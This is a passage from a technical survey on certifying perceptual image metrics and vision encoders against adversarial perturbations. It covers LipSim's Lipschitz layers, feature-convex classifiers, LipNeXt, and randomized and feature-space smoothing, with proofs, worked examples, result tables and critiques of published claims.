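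Given the distances and a classifier's certified radii, one could calculate the share of photographs whose features the attack failed to push out of the certified ball. This would be an upper bound on the share with a valid pixel guarantee, just as empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof about the encoder, which LipSim's design provides. Fine-tuning with FARE doesn't limit how much each layer can stretch distances, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants may still give a bound far above any movement an attack has found.

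## LipSim and other extractors with a proven limit on sensitivity

No layer of LipSim can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network cannot either, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A feature radius of 0.4 is therefore also a pixel radius of 0.4, so there is no need to search for the worst perturbation. The tradeoff is that LipSim agrees with people less often than DreamSim does, and its certified radii are small.

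### Layers that fold but never stretch

Ghazanfari and colleagues use a type of layer that one of them, Alexandre Araujo, had designed earlier with other researchers. For an input $x$ it computes

$$\phi(x)=x-2\,W\,T^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x+b).$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ replaces negative entries with zero. $T$ is a diagonal matrix whose $i$-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row $i$ of $W^\top W$.

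Suppose the input is a single number, with $W=3$ and $b=0$, so that $T=9$. An input of 1 gives $1-2\cdot3\cdot3/9=-1$, while a negative input comes out unchanged. The layer therefore folds the number line at zero, and a weight of 300 would produce the same fold because $T$ grows with $W$.

The general proof is short. Let two inputs differ by $\Delta$, and write $u=W^\top\Delta$. The function $\sigma$ passes on a share $s_i$ of each difference $u_i$, somewhere between 0 and 1. $T$ is large enough that $a^\top W^\top W a\le a^\top T a$ for every vector $a$. Expanding the squared distance between the two outputs then gives

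$$\|\phi(x+\Delta)-\phi(x)\|_2^2\ \le\ \|\Delta\|_2^2-4\sum_i \frac{s_i(1-s_i)\,u_i^2}{T_{ii}}\ \le\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 .$$

LipSim stacks 20 convolutional layers and 7 linear layers of this type, and multiplying their constants still gives 1.

### Learning from DreamSim and from people

DreamSim's three encoders have no known small Lipschitz constant, so Ghazanfari and colleagues could not reuse them. Instead, they trained the new network to imitate DreamSim's output, a method called distillation. The network learns to produce a feature vector close to DreamSim's vector for each ImageNet photograph, both from the photograph itself and from a copy with altered brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. The altered copies teach it to rely less on colour. The training uses no class labels.

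The second stage tunes the network on the NIGHTS triplets, with a loss of the same form as DreamSim's. LipSim's main version is trained to place the variation that people rejected 0.5 farther from the reference than the one they chose, ten times the gap in DreamSim's loss. A larger target gap makes the metric's choices harder to reverse but can also make fewer of them correct.

### What the proofs guarantee

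LipSim uses cosine distance. If every feature vector $f(x)$ has length one, the distance is $d(x_1,x_2)=1-\langle f(x_1),f(x_2)\rangle$. Perturbing the first image by $\delta$ changes it by

$$\bigl|\langle f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1),\,f(x_2)\rangle\bigr|\ \le\ \|f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1)\|_2\ \le\ \|\delta\|_2 .$$

If two photographs are 0.30 apart, their distance stays between 0.20 and 0.40 after a perturbation of l2 size 0.1 to one of them. The limit is tighter for a photograph and its own perturbed copy, because their cosine distance is half the squared distance between their features, and so at most $\|\delta\|_2^2/2$. For a perturbation of size 1, this limit is 0.5, while DreamSim's distance averaged about 0.6 under attack.

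The other guarantee concerns the choice between two variations with feature vectors $v_{\text{near}}$ and $v_{\text{far}}$. The margin $M=d_{\text{far}}-d_{\text{near}}$ equals $\langle f(x),\,v_{\text{near}}-v_{\text{far}}\rangle$, where $x$ is the reference. As with DreamSim, reversing the choice therefore requires moving the reference's features by at least $M$ divided by the distance between the two vectors. LipSim's features move no farther than the pixels do, so the same number is a certified pixel radius:

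$$R=\frac{M}{\|v_{\text{near}}-v_{\text{far}}\|_2}.$$

With a margin of 0.1 and features 0.4 apart, the radius is 0.25, or about 64/255. The general bound from *Lipschitz-Margin Training* would give only $M/2$, or 0.05, because it allows for one distance rising while the other falls by the same amount. When the two variations have similar features, moving the reference changes both distances by similar amounts, and Ghazanfari and colleagues' formula takes this into account.

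The radius covers only changes to the reference image. If an attacker perturbs one of the variations instead, just one distance changes, and the first guarantee protects the choice against perturbations of size up to $M$, which is 0.1 in the example.

### Whether the features have length one

Both proofs assume that feature vectors have length exactly one. Dividing each vector by its length would ensure this, but it could increase the distances between short vectors. LipSim instead projects each vector onto the unit ball by moving it to the nearest point of the ball. Projection never increases distances, but it leaves vectors shorter than one unchanged, so they don't meet the proofs' assumption.

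In the first version of the paper, from October 2023, Ghazanfari and colleagues overlooked this and claimed that every image's features have length one. The later version adds a constant vector to the features before the projection to make them longer, and LipSim abstains if the length is still below one. It never abstained on the NIGHTS dataset, because every image's features had length at least one before the projection.

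That check covers the original images, but the proofs also use the features of the perturbed image. Write $z(x)$ for the features before projection. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can shorten $z(x)$ by at most $\epsilon$, so the condition holds for all such perturbations if

$$\|z(x)\|_2\ge 1+\epsilon .$$

For a radius of 0.25, the reference's features need a length of at least 1.25. The paper doesn't report whether they have it.

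The certified choices turn out to be valid anyway. Cosine distance divides by the length of $z(x+\delta)$, and dividing by a positive number cannot change which variation is closer. Only the sign of the following inner product matters:

$$\langle z(x+\delta),\,v_{\text{near}}-v_{\text{far}}\rangle\ \ge\ \|z(x)\|_2\,M-\|\delta\|_2\,\|v_{\text{near}}-v_{\text{far}}\|_2 .$$

It stays positive up to a radius of $\|z(x)\|_2\,R$, with $v_{\text{near}}$ and $v_{\text{far}}$ scaled to length one. This radius is at least as large as the published one when the reference's features have length one or more. If they had length 1.5, the radius of 0.25 in the example would become 0.375. Ghazanfari and colleagues use the smaller radius and don't report the lengths, so the possible gain is unknown.

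The limit on distances holds only if the perturbed features have length at least one, though ignoring this condition causes a tiny error for small perturbations. Without the condition, if the original features have length one, a perturbation of size 0.42 can change a cosine distance by at most 0.43, but one of size 1 could change it by up to 1.41. LipSim abstains when a perturbation shortens the features to less than one, so an attacker might be able to prevent an answer without reversing it.

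### Certified scores and scores under attack

The table gives 2AFC scores on NIGHTS, in per cent, for the networks that learned from DreamSim. A certified score counts a triplet only if LipSim's choice matches the human choice and is certified at the given l2 radius.

| Score | Target gap 0.2 | Target gap 0.4 | Target gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.58 | 83.33 | 82.89 |
| Certified at 36/255 | 62.88 | 65.40 | 66.39 |
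| Certified at 72/255 | 35.36 | 43.69 | 44.90 |
| Certified at 108/255 | 11.18 | 21.11 | 23.46 |

Raising the target gap from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the score without an attack by 2.7 points and doubled the certified score at the largest radius. Ghazanfari and colleagues also trained networks to imitate DINO or OpenCLIP. The DreamSim version has the best certified score only at 36/255, although they describe its certified scores as the best. With a target gap of 0.5, the OpenCLIP version scored higher at the other two radii, with 45.12% at 72/255 and 25.38% at 108/255.

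Under the APGD attack on the reference image, LipSim scored 82.89% at l2 size 0.5, 79.82% at 1, 72.20% at 2 and 61.84% at 3. DreamSim scored 0.93% at size 2. The LipSim results almost certainly come from the network with a target gap of 0.2, since that network has the same score without an attack, 85.58%. They should not be combined with the certified scores for a target gap of 0.5.

For the network with a target gap of 0.2, the proof certifies 11.18% of triplets at an l2 perturbation size of 108/255, or 0.42, while 82.89% remain correct under attack at the slightly larger size of 0.5. The true score at 0.5 could be almost anywhere below 82.89%. Part of the difference may exist because the attack is too weak. At an l-infinity size of 0.03, LipSim scored 75.27% under ordinary PGD but only 15.19% under APGD, so a stronger attack might lower the l2 scores as well.

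Much of the difference probably comes from the proof, which assumes that the attacker can move the features by the full size of the pixel change, straight towards the other variation. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out that Lipschitz certificates are pessimistic because there may be no allowed input that produces the output change the proof guards against. *Lipschitz Thinking* adds that a certificate underestimates the distance to the boundary wherever the score changes more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows. LipSim's features seem to move less than they could. When Ghazanfari and colleagues used perturbations of l2 size 1 to move the features of photographs as far as possible, the LipSim distances stayed close to zero, well below the 0.5 that the proof allows.

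### Small radii and lost agreement

A radius of 108/255 covers a change of up to 108 brightness levels in one colour value, or of one level in up to 11,664 values, which is less than 8% of the values in a 224 by 224 image. A one-level change to every value has an l2 size of 1.52.

The published radius $R$ can never exceed 1, however the network is trained, because the margin is the inner product of a unit vector with $v_{\text{near}}-v_{\text{far}}$. Covering all changes of one brightness level would require a radius of 1.52, and the attacks on other metrics often allowed changes of four or eight levels. Using the unprojected length in the formula removes this limit, but only for images whose features are long enough. Adding a larger constant vector would lengthen all the features, but it would also make their directions more similar and shrink the margins.

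LipSim's main version agrees with people on 82.89% of NIGHTS triplets, compared with 96.16% for DreamSim, so it disagrees with them more than four times as often. Adversarial fine-tuning reduces agreement less. The CLIP encoder that Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned with TeCoA scored 92.3% without an attack and 78.5% under an APGD attack of l2 size 3, although they had not tuned it on human judgments. The version of LipSim that was tested under attack scored 85.58% and 61.84%. An encoder made robust by training alone can therefore be more accurate both with and without an attack, but it has no certificates.

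The difference in network type may explain part of the loss. DreamSim's encoders are vision transformers, which use attention layers to combine information from different parts of an image. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that most standard layers have a Lipschitz constant but attention does not. LipSim used 27 layers of a more restricted kind to imitate three large transformers.

LipSim's features are also less useful for classification than DreamSim's. Ghazanfari and colleagues labelled photographs from ten ImageNet classes by their ten nearest neighbours in feature space. The labels were correct for 85.32% of photographs with LipSim and 99.03% with DreamSim.

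On Zhang and colleagues' triplets, the version with a target gap of 0.5 agreed with the majority of judges 74.29% of the time, but its certified score was 31.20% at 36/255 and 6.77% at 108/255. The network had not been trained on these triplets, and, as with the hardened CLIP encoders, two distorted copies of one patch may also be too similar to leave a large margin.

A certified classifier could use LipSim's features in place of LPIPS. Every feature radius certified by Voráček and Hein's method would then also be a pixel radius. If the classifier uses Euclidean distance between the projected features, the features don't need to have length one, because the projection never stretches distances. The radii would still be modest, because even two prototypes of length one at right angles are each only 0.71 from the boundary between them.

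### Feature-convex classifiers

A Lipschitz extractor can also be combined with a head that has no useful Lipschitz constant. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-class classifier that computes features $\varphi(x)$ and passes them to a convex function $g$. If $g$ is positive, the classifier predicts the "sensitive" class, such as spam. The method certifies only this class, because a spammer wants spam to look harmless and has no reason to make harmless email look like spam.

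A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. If the features move from $z$ to $z'$, then

$$g(z')\ \ge\ g(z)+\langle\nabla g(z),\,z'-z\rangle\ \ge\ g(z)-\|\nabla g(z)\|_2\,\|z'-z\|_2 .$$

The value stays positive as long as the features move by less than $g(z)/\|\nabla g(z)\|_2$. This is a feature-space certificate. Dividing it by the Lipschitz constant $L$ of $\varphi$ gives the pixel radius

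$$r(x)=\frac{g(\varphi(x))}{L\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_2}.$$

With $g=2$, a gradient of length 5 and $L=\sqrt2$, the feature radius is 0.4 and the pixel radius is 0.28.

The formula needs the gradient of $g$ at only one point. For example, with a single feature, $g(z)=z^2-1$ has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit. At $z=2$, the value is 3 and the slope is 4, which gives a feature radius of 0.75. The nearest boundary, at $z=1$, is 1 away, so the certificate is correct. The formula would fail for the other class. At $z=0.5$, the value is −0.75 and the slope is 1, so the formula would give a radius of 0.75, but the boundary is only 0.5 away.

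Convexity restricts what the classifier can learn. Without a feature map, the non-sensitive class has to occupy a convex region of pixel space, one that contains the whole line between any two of its points. As Pfrommer (2023) explains in a shorter article of the same title, the feature map removes this restriction. He also reports that the convex network he and his colleagues trained without a feature map reached only 73.4% accuracy on its CIFAR-10 cat and dog training images, although they had proved that some convex classifier fits all of them.

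In their experiments, Pfrommer and colleagues used the map

$$\varphi(x)=(x-\mu,\ |x-\mu|),$$

where $\mu$ is the average value of each colour channel. Each half of the vector moves by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, so $L\le\sqrt2$. Calculating a radius takes milliseconds, and they found the l2 and l-infinity radii comparable to those of much slower methods.

This feature map is not perceptual. It contains all the pixel values, and distances between its outputs match human similarity judgments hardly better than pixel distances do. But the theorem requires only a known Lipschitz constant, so LipSim's projected features, which have $L=1$, could replace it. Such a classifier might work as a filter for altered copies of banned images, because people who upload them only want to avoid detection.

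Large certified radii can be misleading in this setting. Pfrommer and colleagues add a constant to $g$ to shift the decision threshold. Raising the constant increases every radius for the sensitive class but also misclassifies more inputs from the other class. In the limit, the classifier assigns every input to the sensitive class, with infinite certified radii.

### Larger Lipschitz networks

Lipschitz networks have improved since LipSim, though mostly as classifiers. Several newer designs avoid the problem with attention by exchanging information between image positions in simpler ways. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) adapts a vision transformer that shifts features between neighbouring positions, and reports the best certified robustness among transformer-based networks at the time.

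Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with up to two billion parameters. The networks use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances exactly, so multiplying the Lipschitz constants of many such layers does not loosen the bound. With layers that shrink distances, the true constant can be much smaller than the bound. Earlier designs computed an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted weights at every step. *LipNeXt* updates the matrix directly while keeping it orthogonal, which takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per update.

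LipNeXt also shifts some channels one position horizontally or vertically, and values that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. Hu and colleagues prove that such shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only single-channel convolutions with this wrap-around that preserve all distances. The network then takes the absolute value of some channels, which folds the number line as LipSim's layer does in the one-number example.

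The table compares ImageNet classifiers, with results in per cent. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz networks, and BRONet was also trained on artificially generated images. The two LipNeXt results come from separate networks, one for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
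| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of a network with less than a twentieth of its parameters. Its 8-point gain at radius 1 matters more for usable certificates, but the LipNeXt network used there has an ordinary accuracy 16 points lower than the one used for the smaller radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had already certified 37% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1, though with high confidence rather than certainty.

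Results on CIFAR-10 give an idea of what newer layers could do for LipSim. SLL is the type of layer that LipSim uses.

| Network | Generated training images | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL, 236 million parameters | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| SLL, 83 million | Yes | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
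| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

When both are trained without generated images, LipNeXt is much more accurate than SLL but has a lower certified accuracy at 108/255. A much smaller SLL network trained with generated images has a higher certified accuracy at every radius than the LipNeXt network trained without them. More training images may therefore improve LipSim's certificates at the larger radii at least as much as newer layers would.

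Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt on class labels and do not test how well its features agree with human judgments of similarity. Removing its final classification layer would leave an extractor with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which could then learn from DreamSim or the NIGHTS triplets, as LipSim did. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of images and captions, like CLIP's, to future work.

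## Certifying an existing encoder by adding random noise

LipSim's guarantee depends on specially designed layers, so it can't cover an already trained encoder such as CLIP or DreamSim. Randomized smoothing works with any network, but Cohen and colleagues used it to certify classifiers, by counting how often each label comes up among noisy copies of an image. Counting doesn't work for an encoder, because it returns a vector and two noisy copies almost never give exactly the same one. Researchers have instead used the centre of the noisy vectors or their average. Either way, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed encoder, and the original stays as sensitive as before.

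### The centre of the noisy outputs

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) computes the network's output for many copies of an input, each with different Gaussian noise added. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of these outputs. The method works for any kind of output where the distance between two outputs can be measured, including feature vectors, whole images and a face detector's bounding boxes.

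Let $c$ be the smoothed output for an image $x$, and $c'$ the smoothed output for an attacked image $x'$ at most $\epsilon$ away in l2 distance. Suppose that a ball of radius $R$ around $c$ contains more than half of the noisy outputs for every such $x'$. The smallest ball that contains half of the outputs for $x'$ then has a radius of at most $R$, and its centre is $c'$. Since one ball holds more than half of the outputs for $x'$ and the other holds at least half, they share some point $y$. By the triangle inequality,

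$$d(c,c')\le d(c,y)+d(y,c')\le 2R .$$

The proof needs only the triangle inequality and symmetry (the distance from $y$ to $c'$ equals the distance from $c'$ to $y$).

To find $R$ without trying every $x'$, Kumar and Goldstein use the inequality behind Cohen and colleagues' radius. If a noisy output lands in a given ball with probability $p$ at $x$, it lands there with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon/\sigma)$ at $x'$. The ball around $c$ must therefore contain slightly more than a fraction $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ of the noisy outputs at $x$. This fraction is 84% for $\epsilon=\sigma$ and 98% for $\epsilon=2\sigma$.

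The bound depends on how widely the noise scatters the outputs, so it doesn't shrink to zero as the perturbation does. Even for a tiny $\epsilon$, $R$ is the radius of a ball that holds half of the noisy outputs. If $R$ is 0.3, the bound is 0.6, which is too large for a certificate with a feature radius of 0.4.

Computing the smallest ball exactly can be very slow. Kumar and Goldstein instead choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The ball centred on that output has at most twice the smallest possible radius, which raises the bound from $2R$ to $3R$. By default they draw 10,000 noisy copies to find the centre and a million to compute the certificate, with 99% confidence. Each example took one to three minutes on one graphics card.

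### Squared distances

LPIPS in its original form and cosine distance between vectors of length one are both proportional to squared Euclidean distances, which break the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a number line, the squared distances between neighbours are 1 and 1, but the squared distance between the ends is 4. Squared distances satisfy only the weaker rule

$$d(a,c)\le 2\bigl(d(a,b)+d(b,c)\bigr).$$

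With this rule, the bound for the exact centre rises from $2R$ to $4R$. The sampled version applies the rule twice. The ball around the chosen sample may have four times the radius of the best one, so the bound becomes $2(R+4R)=10R$.

Most of that increase comes from squaring. A squared distance of $10R$ is a Euclidean distance of about $3.2\sqrt R$, while the ordinary bound applied to Euclidean distances gives $3\sqrt R$. Users of LPIPS can avoid the extra loss by taking the square root first, as Voráček and Hein did.

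Kumar and Goldstein's LPIPS experiment certified the images that a generator, BigGAN, produces from a 128-dimensional vector when an attacker changes that vector by an l2 norm of 0.01 to 0.05. It did not certify LPIPS features against pixel changes. To certify an encoder, one would smooth its feature vectors and measure the Euclidean distance between them.

### The average of the noisy features

Averaging is simpler when all feature vectors have length one. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, prove that the average over Gaussian noise then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

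$$L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\approx\frac{0.8}{\sigma}.$$

This holds for any network and any number of features. With σ = 0.5, $L$ is about 1.6, so a feature radius of 0.4 gives a pixel radius of 0.25. The feature radius must be measured from the image's averaged features, and the classifier must use averaged features too.

Pautov and colleagues apply this to few-shot learning, in which a classifier has to recognise new classes from a few examples. Their classifier averages the features of each class's examples into a prototype and then works like Voráček and Hein's. The feature radius is the distance to the flat boundary between the two nearest prototypes. The printed formula for this radius mistakenly divides by the squared distance between the prototypes instead of the distance itself, which doubles the radius for prototypes 0.5 apart. The paper's pseudocode contains the same error,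 so if the experiments followed it, some of the published radii are too large.

The exact average would take infinitely many noisy copies. With a finite number, random errors make the squared distance to a prototype $c$ too large on average. Pautov and colleagues therefore compute two averages, $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$, from separate noisy copies and use

$$\langle \hat g_1-c,\ \hat g_2-c\rangle .$$

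The errors in the two averages are independent, so the expected value is exactly the squared distance from the true average to the prototype. On a small network, certifying an image took about 0.04 seconds with batches of 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds with batches of 100,000.

### A lower bound on cosine similarity

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, also average the noisy features, but they compare the result with the original encoder's features for the clean image. Let $f$ be an encoder whose feature vectors have length one, and let $\eta$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. The smoothed encoder is

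$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\bigl[f(x+\eta)\bigr].$$

The bound depends on how well the original encoder withstands random noise. Xia and colleagues measure this with the Gaussian robustness score

$$\hat S(x)=\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\mathbb{E}_\eta\bigl[\cos\bigl(f(x+\eta),\,f(x)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The score is 1 if noise never changes the features and 0.5 if the noisy features are on average at right angles to the clean ones. The theorem concerns any attacked image $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon$. If $\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x))>\epsilon/\sigma$, then

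$$\cos\bigl(\hat f(x'),\,f(x)\bigr)\ \ge\ 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\hat S(x)\bigr)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

The proof fixes the clean features $v=f(x)$ and reduces the feature vector of any image $u$ to a score, $(1+\langle f(u),v\rangle)/2$, between 0 and 1. The noise-averaged score $\hat S$ has the same bound as the probabilities in center smoothing, so if an attacker moves the image by $\epsilon$ from $x$ to $x'$, then $\hat S(x')\ge\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x))-\epsilon/\sigma)$.

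The average of the inner products with $v$ equals the inner product of $v$ with the average vector, so the lower limit on the score is also a lower limit on $\langle\hat f(x'),v\rangle$. The average vector has length at most one because it averages vectors of length one. The theorem's condition ensures that the inner product is positive, so dividing it by that length to get the cosine cannot decrease it.

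For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and the noisy features have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 to the clean ones. Then $\hat S$ is 0.95 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is about 1.645. For an attack of l2 size 0.25, $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 0.5, and the bound is $2\,\Phi(1.145)-1$, or about 0.75. For an attack of size 0.5, the bound falls to 0.48.

### From the cosine bound to a label

A lower bound $b$ on cosine similarity becomes an upper bound on feature distance:

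$$\|\hat f(x')-f(x)\|_2\le\sqrt{2-2b}\,.$$

This holds whether or not the user scales the smoothed features back to length one. In the example, $b=0.75$ gives a distance of 0.71. If the head gives the same label throughout a ball of radius $r$ around $f(x)$, the label can't change as long as $\sqrt{2-2b}<r$. Solving for the size of the attack gives the pixel radius

$$\epsilon<\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\hat S(x)\bigr)-\Phi^{-1}\Bigl(1-\frac{r^2}{4}\Bigr)\right).$$

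In the earlier example of two prototypes at right angles, a goldfinch photograph whose features match its own prototype has a feature radius $r$ of 0.77. With $\hat S=0.95$ and σ = 0.5, the pixel radius is about 0.30. Any perturbation of l2 size below 0.30 leaves the label unchanged. This guarantee covers every step from pixels to label and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for the original encoder.

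With a feature radius of only 0.4, the same photograph gets no guarantee, because the noise alone may have moved the smoothed features 0.45 from the clean ones. The formula gives a positive radius only if the average cosine similarity under noise exceeds 0.92.

The guarantee holds only if the classifier uses the smoothed features of the image it receives. A classifier that uses CLIP's or DreamSim's ordinary features gets no protection, however high the score $\hat S$ is, because the perturbations that moved DreamSim's features by an average of 1.1 still work on the original encoder. Smoothing may also change how well the features agree with human judgments, so a smoothed perceptual metric would need its own 2AFC test, which Xia and colleagues do not report.

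A bound that works with every head is weaker than one made for a particular head. The proof holds for any fixed unit vector $v$, including the direction from one prototype to the other. If the averaged goldfinch features are at right angles to the wrong prototype, using that direction raises the pixel radius in the example from 0.30 to 0.45. But it requires a new calculation for every pair of classes, while the general bound needs only one score per image.

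### Making the features steadier under noise

Ordinary encoders handle strong noise badly, which keeps $\hat S$ low. Xia and colleagues therefore add two modules and leave the encoder unchanged. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans the noisy image before it enters the encoder, and a "smoothness mapper" then corrects the features. They train both modules, without class labels, to bring the features of noisy images close to those of the clean originals. The theorem still applies to the encoder and its two modules as a single network.

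Xia and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, another encoder trained on images and captions. They trained the modules on 5,000 ImageNet photographs in 50 classes and tested them on 2,500 other photographs from the same classes. They estimated each photograph's score from 10,000 noisy copies. The table shows results for σ = 0.5. It gives the percentage of photographs with a cosine bound above 0.5 at two attack sizes, and the average l2 radius within which the bound stays above 0.5.

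| Encoder | Added modules | Size 0.25 | Size 0.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.101 |
| CLIP | Yes | 94.3 | 37.2 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | No | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.134 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 98.1 | 56.4 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | No | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.009 |
| EVA-CLIP | Yes | 74.0 | 22.0 | 0.363 |

Smoothing certifies very little without the modules. When they are added, the average radii for CLIP and SigLIP 2 imply an average cosine similarity under noise of about 0.9, the same value as in the worked example.

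A cosine bound of 0.5 is a weak guarantee for a classifier. It allows the features to move by 60 degrees, or a Euclidean distance of 1, which is more than the 0.77 in the example with two prototypes.

Xia and colleagues also attacked the complete smoothed encoders with APGD, searching for the l2 perturbation that most reduced the cosine similarity to the clean features. With both CLIP and SigLIP 2, the similarity stayed above 0.5 for every photograph at size 1 and for at least 97% at size 2. At size 4, it stayed above 0.5 for 58.2% with CLIP and 45.8% with SigLIP 2. The proof, however, certifies almost nothing at size 0.75. As with LipSim, the gap between the proof and the attack results may come from an overly conservative proof or a weak attack.

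The certified figures also don't allow for sampling error. Xia and colleagues describe a confidence bound for ordinary randomized smoothing, their comparison method, but none for $\hat S$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a margin of about 0.019 for 10,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence. Subtracting this margin from a score of 0.95 would reduce the pixel radius in the example from 0.30 to 0.22. Using more copies or a sharper inequality would recover part of the lost radius.

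### Certified labels and captions

For classification, Xia and colleagues trained a small head on the 50 classes. With CLIP and σ = 0.5, they report a certified accuracy of 79.0% for perturbations of l2 size 0.25, 72.6% for 0.5 and 50.0% for 1. Ordinary randomized smoothing of the same network reached 79.0%, 73.3% and 53.0%. Certifying the features therefore gave no larger radii than certifying the label directly. These scores are not comparable with Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, which covered all 1,000 classes.

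These radii are too large to come from the features in the table. At size 0.75, only 0.8% of photographs had a CLIP cosine bound above 0.5, yet the reported certified accuracy is 63.6%. To certify a label with a bound of 0.5 or less, the clean features must be more than 60 degrees from every class boundary. At most two classes can contain such features, because no more than two certified regions that wide can fit without overlapping. Margins alone therefore can't explain the larger radii, although Xia and colleagues attribute them to wide margins between classes.

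They probably certified the output of the head's own trained layer. The theorem allows this because an encoder followed by a layer is still a network, and its output here also has length one. But such a certificate applies only to that head and can't be reused for other tasks.

Finding the right caption for a photograph is a better test of reusable features, because Xia and colleagues compared captions directly with the encoder's output. On MS COCO, a set of photographs with captions, CLIP with the two modules ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of photographs without an attack. With σ = 0.25, its top caption was certified as correct for 19.6% of photographs against attacks of l2 size 0.125, and for 10.8% at size 0.25. Captions for similar scenes have similar features, so the margins between them are small.

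The paper also reports 9.3% at size 0.5, which is hard to explain. At that noise level and size, no ImageNet photograph had a cosine bound above 0.5, and telling similar captions apart requires a much higher bound.

### Multimodal models with smoothed encoders

Xia and colleagues also put smoothed encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and a similar model, OpenFlamingo. They tested them with three attacks that change each pixel value by up to 16/255 to push an image's features towards those of a chosen target. Under the strongest attack, FOA, smoothing alone raised LLaVA's accuracy at classifying photographs from 3.8% to 70.4%, and smoothing with the two modules raised it to 87.2%. Without smoothing, LLaVA scored 24.8% with the adversarially trained encoder FARE and 29.0% with another, TeCoA.

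No certificate covers these results. On a 224 by 224 image, a change of 16/255 to every value has an l2 size of about 24, far beyond any radius the theorem gave. The models also averaged only eight noisy copies, for which the same sampling margin would be about 0.66. The attackers had access to the encoder and the modules, but the paper doesn't report whether they averaged their gradients over the noise, as attackers of E-LPIPS did. Averaging might make the attack stronger.

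With eight copies, LLaVA took only 0.89 seconds per image, compared with 0.53 seconds for one copy and 4.04 seconds for 64. When the attack size doubled to 32/255, accuracy under FOA fell to 35.2%.

### Adding the noise after the encoder

The methods so far run the encoder on every noisy copy. *FS-IQA* runs it once and adds the noise to the features, which takes much less computation. A frozen network computes the features, a small trained module reduces them to 512 numbers between 0 and 1, and a second trained module turns them into an image quality score. The method adds Gaussian noise to the 512 numbers 2,000 times and returns the median score.

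An existing theorem for medians bounds this score when the features move by a limited distance. If the features move by at most one standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma_f$, the new median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original noisy scores. This bound is proven, apart from a small chance of sampling error, but it covers only changes in features.

To get a pixel radius $\epsilon_x$, *FS-IQA* divides $\sigma_f$ by $\|J(x)\|_2$, the largest singular value of the Jacobian at the image:

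$$\epsilon_x=\frac{\sigma_f}{\|J(x)\|_2}.$$

The paper calls the result certified, but this step is an estimate because the derivatives describe the features exactly only for infinitely small changes. For example, the single-pixel feature $f(x)=x^2$ has a slope of 0.2 at $x=0.1$. With $\sigma_f=0.1$, the formula allows the pixel to change by 0.5. But raising the pixel from 0.1 to 0.6 moves the feature from 0.01 to 0.36, a change of 0.35, which is 3.5 times the permitted distance of 0.1.

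*FS-IQA* abstains when the Jacobian's norm is below 0.001, which happened for 1.5% of images. This removes the most extreme radii, but the others are still not guaranteed. A proof would need an upper limit on the Jacobian's norm at every image within $\epsilon_x$, and computing that limit for DreamSim is as hard as bounding its sensitivity.

On KADID-10k, *FS-IQA*'s scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with human ratings at a noise level of 0.5, averaged over versions built on LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim. The best method that added noise to the pixels reached 0.50 at the same nominal noise level. The comparison favours *FS-IQA*, because 0.5 in features and 0.5 in pixels are different amounts of noise. If the features are very sensitive, the feature noise corresponds to a tiny pixel radius. A fair comparison would fix the pixel radius and the width of the guaranteed range.

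Computing a score took 40 milliseconds without the bounds and 7.5 seconds with them. Methods that add noise to the pixels and then remove it with a denoiser needed about 10 seconds in either case.

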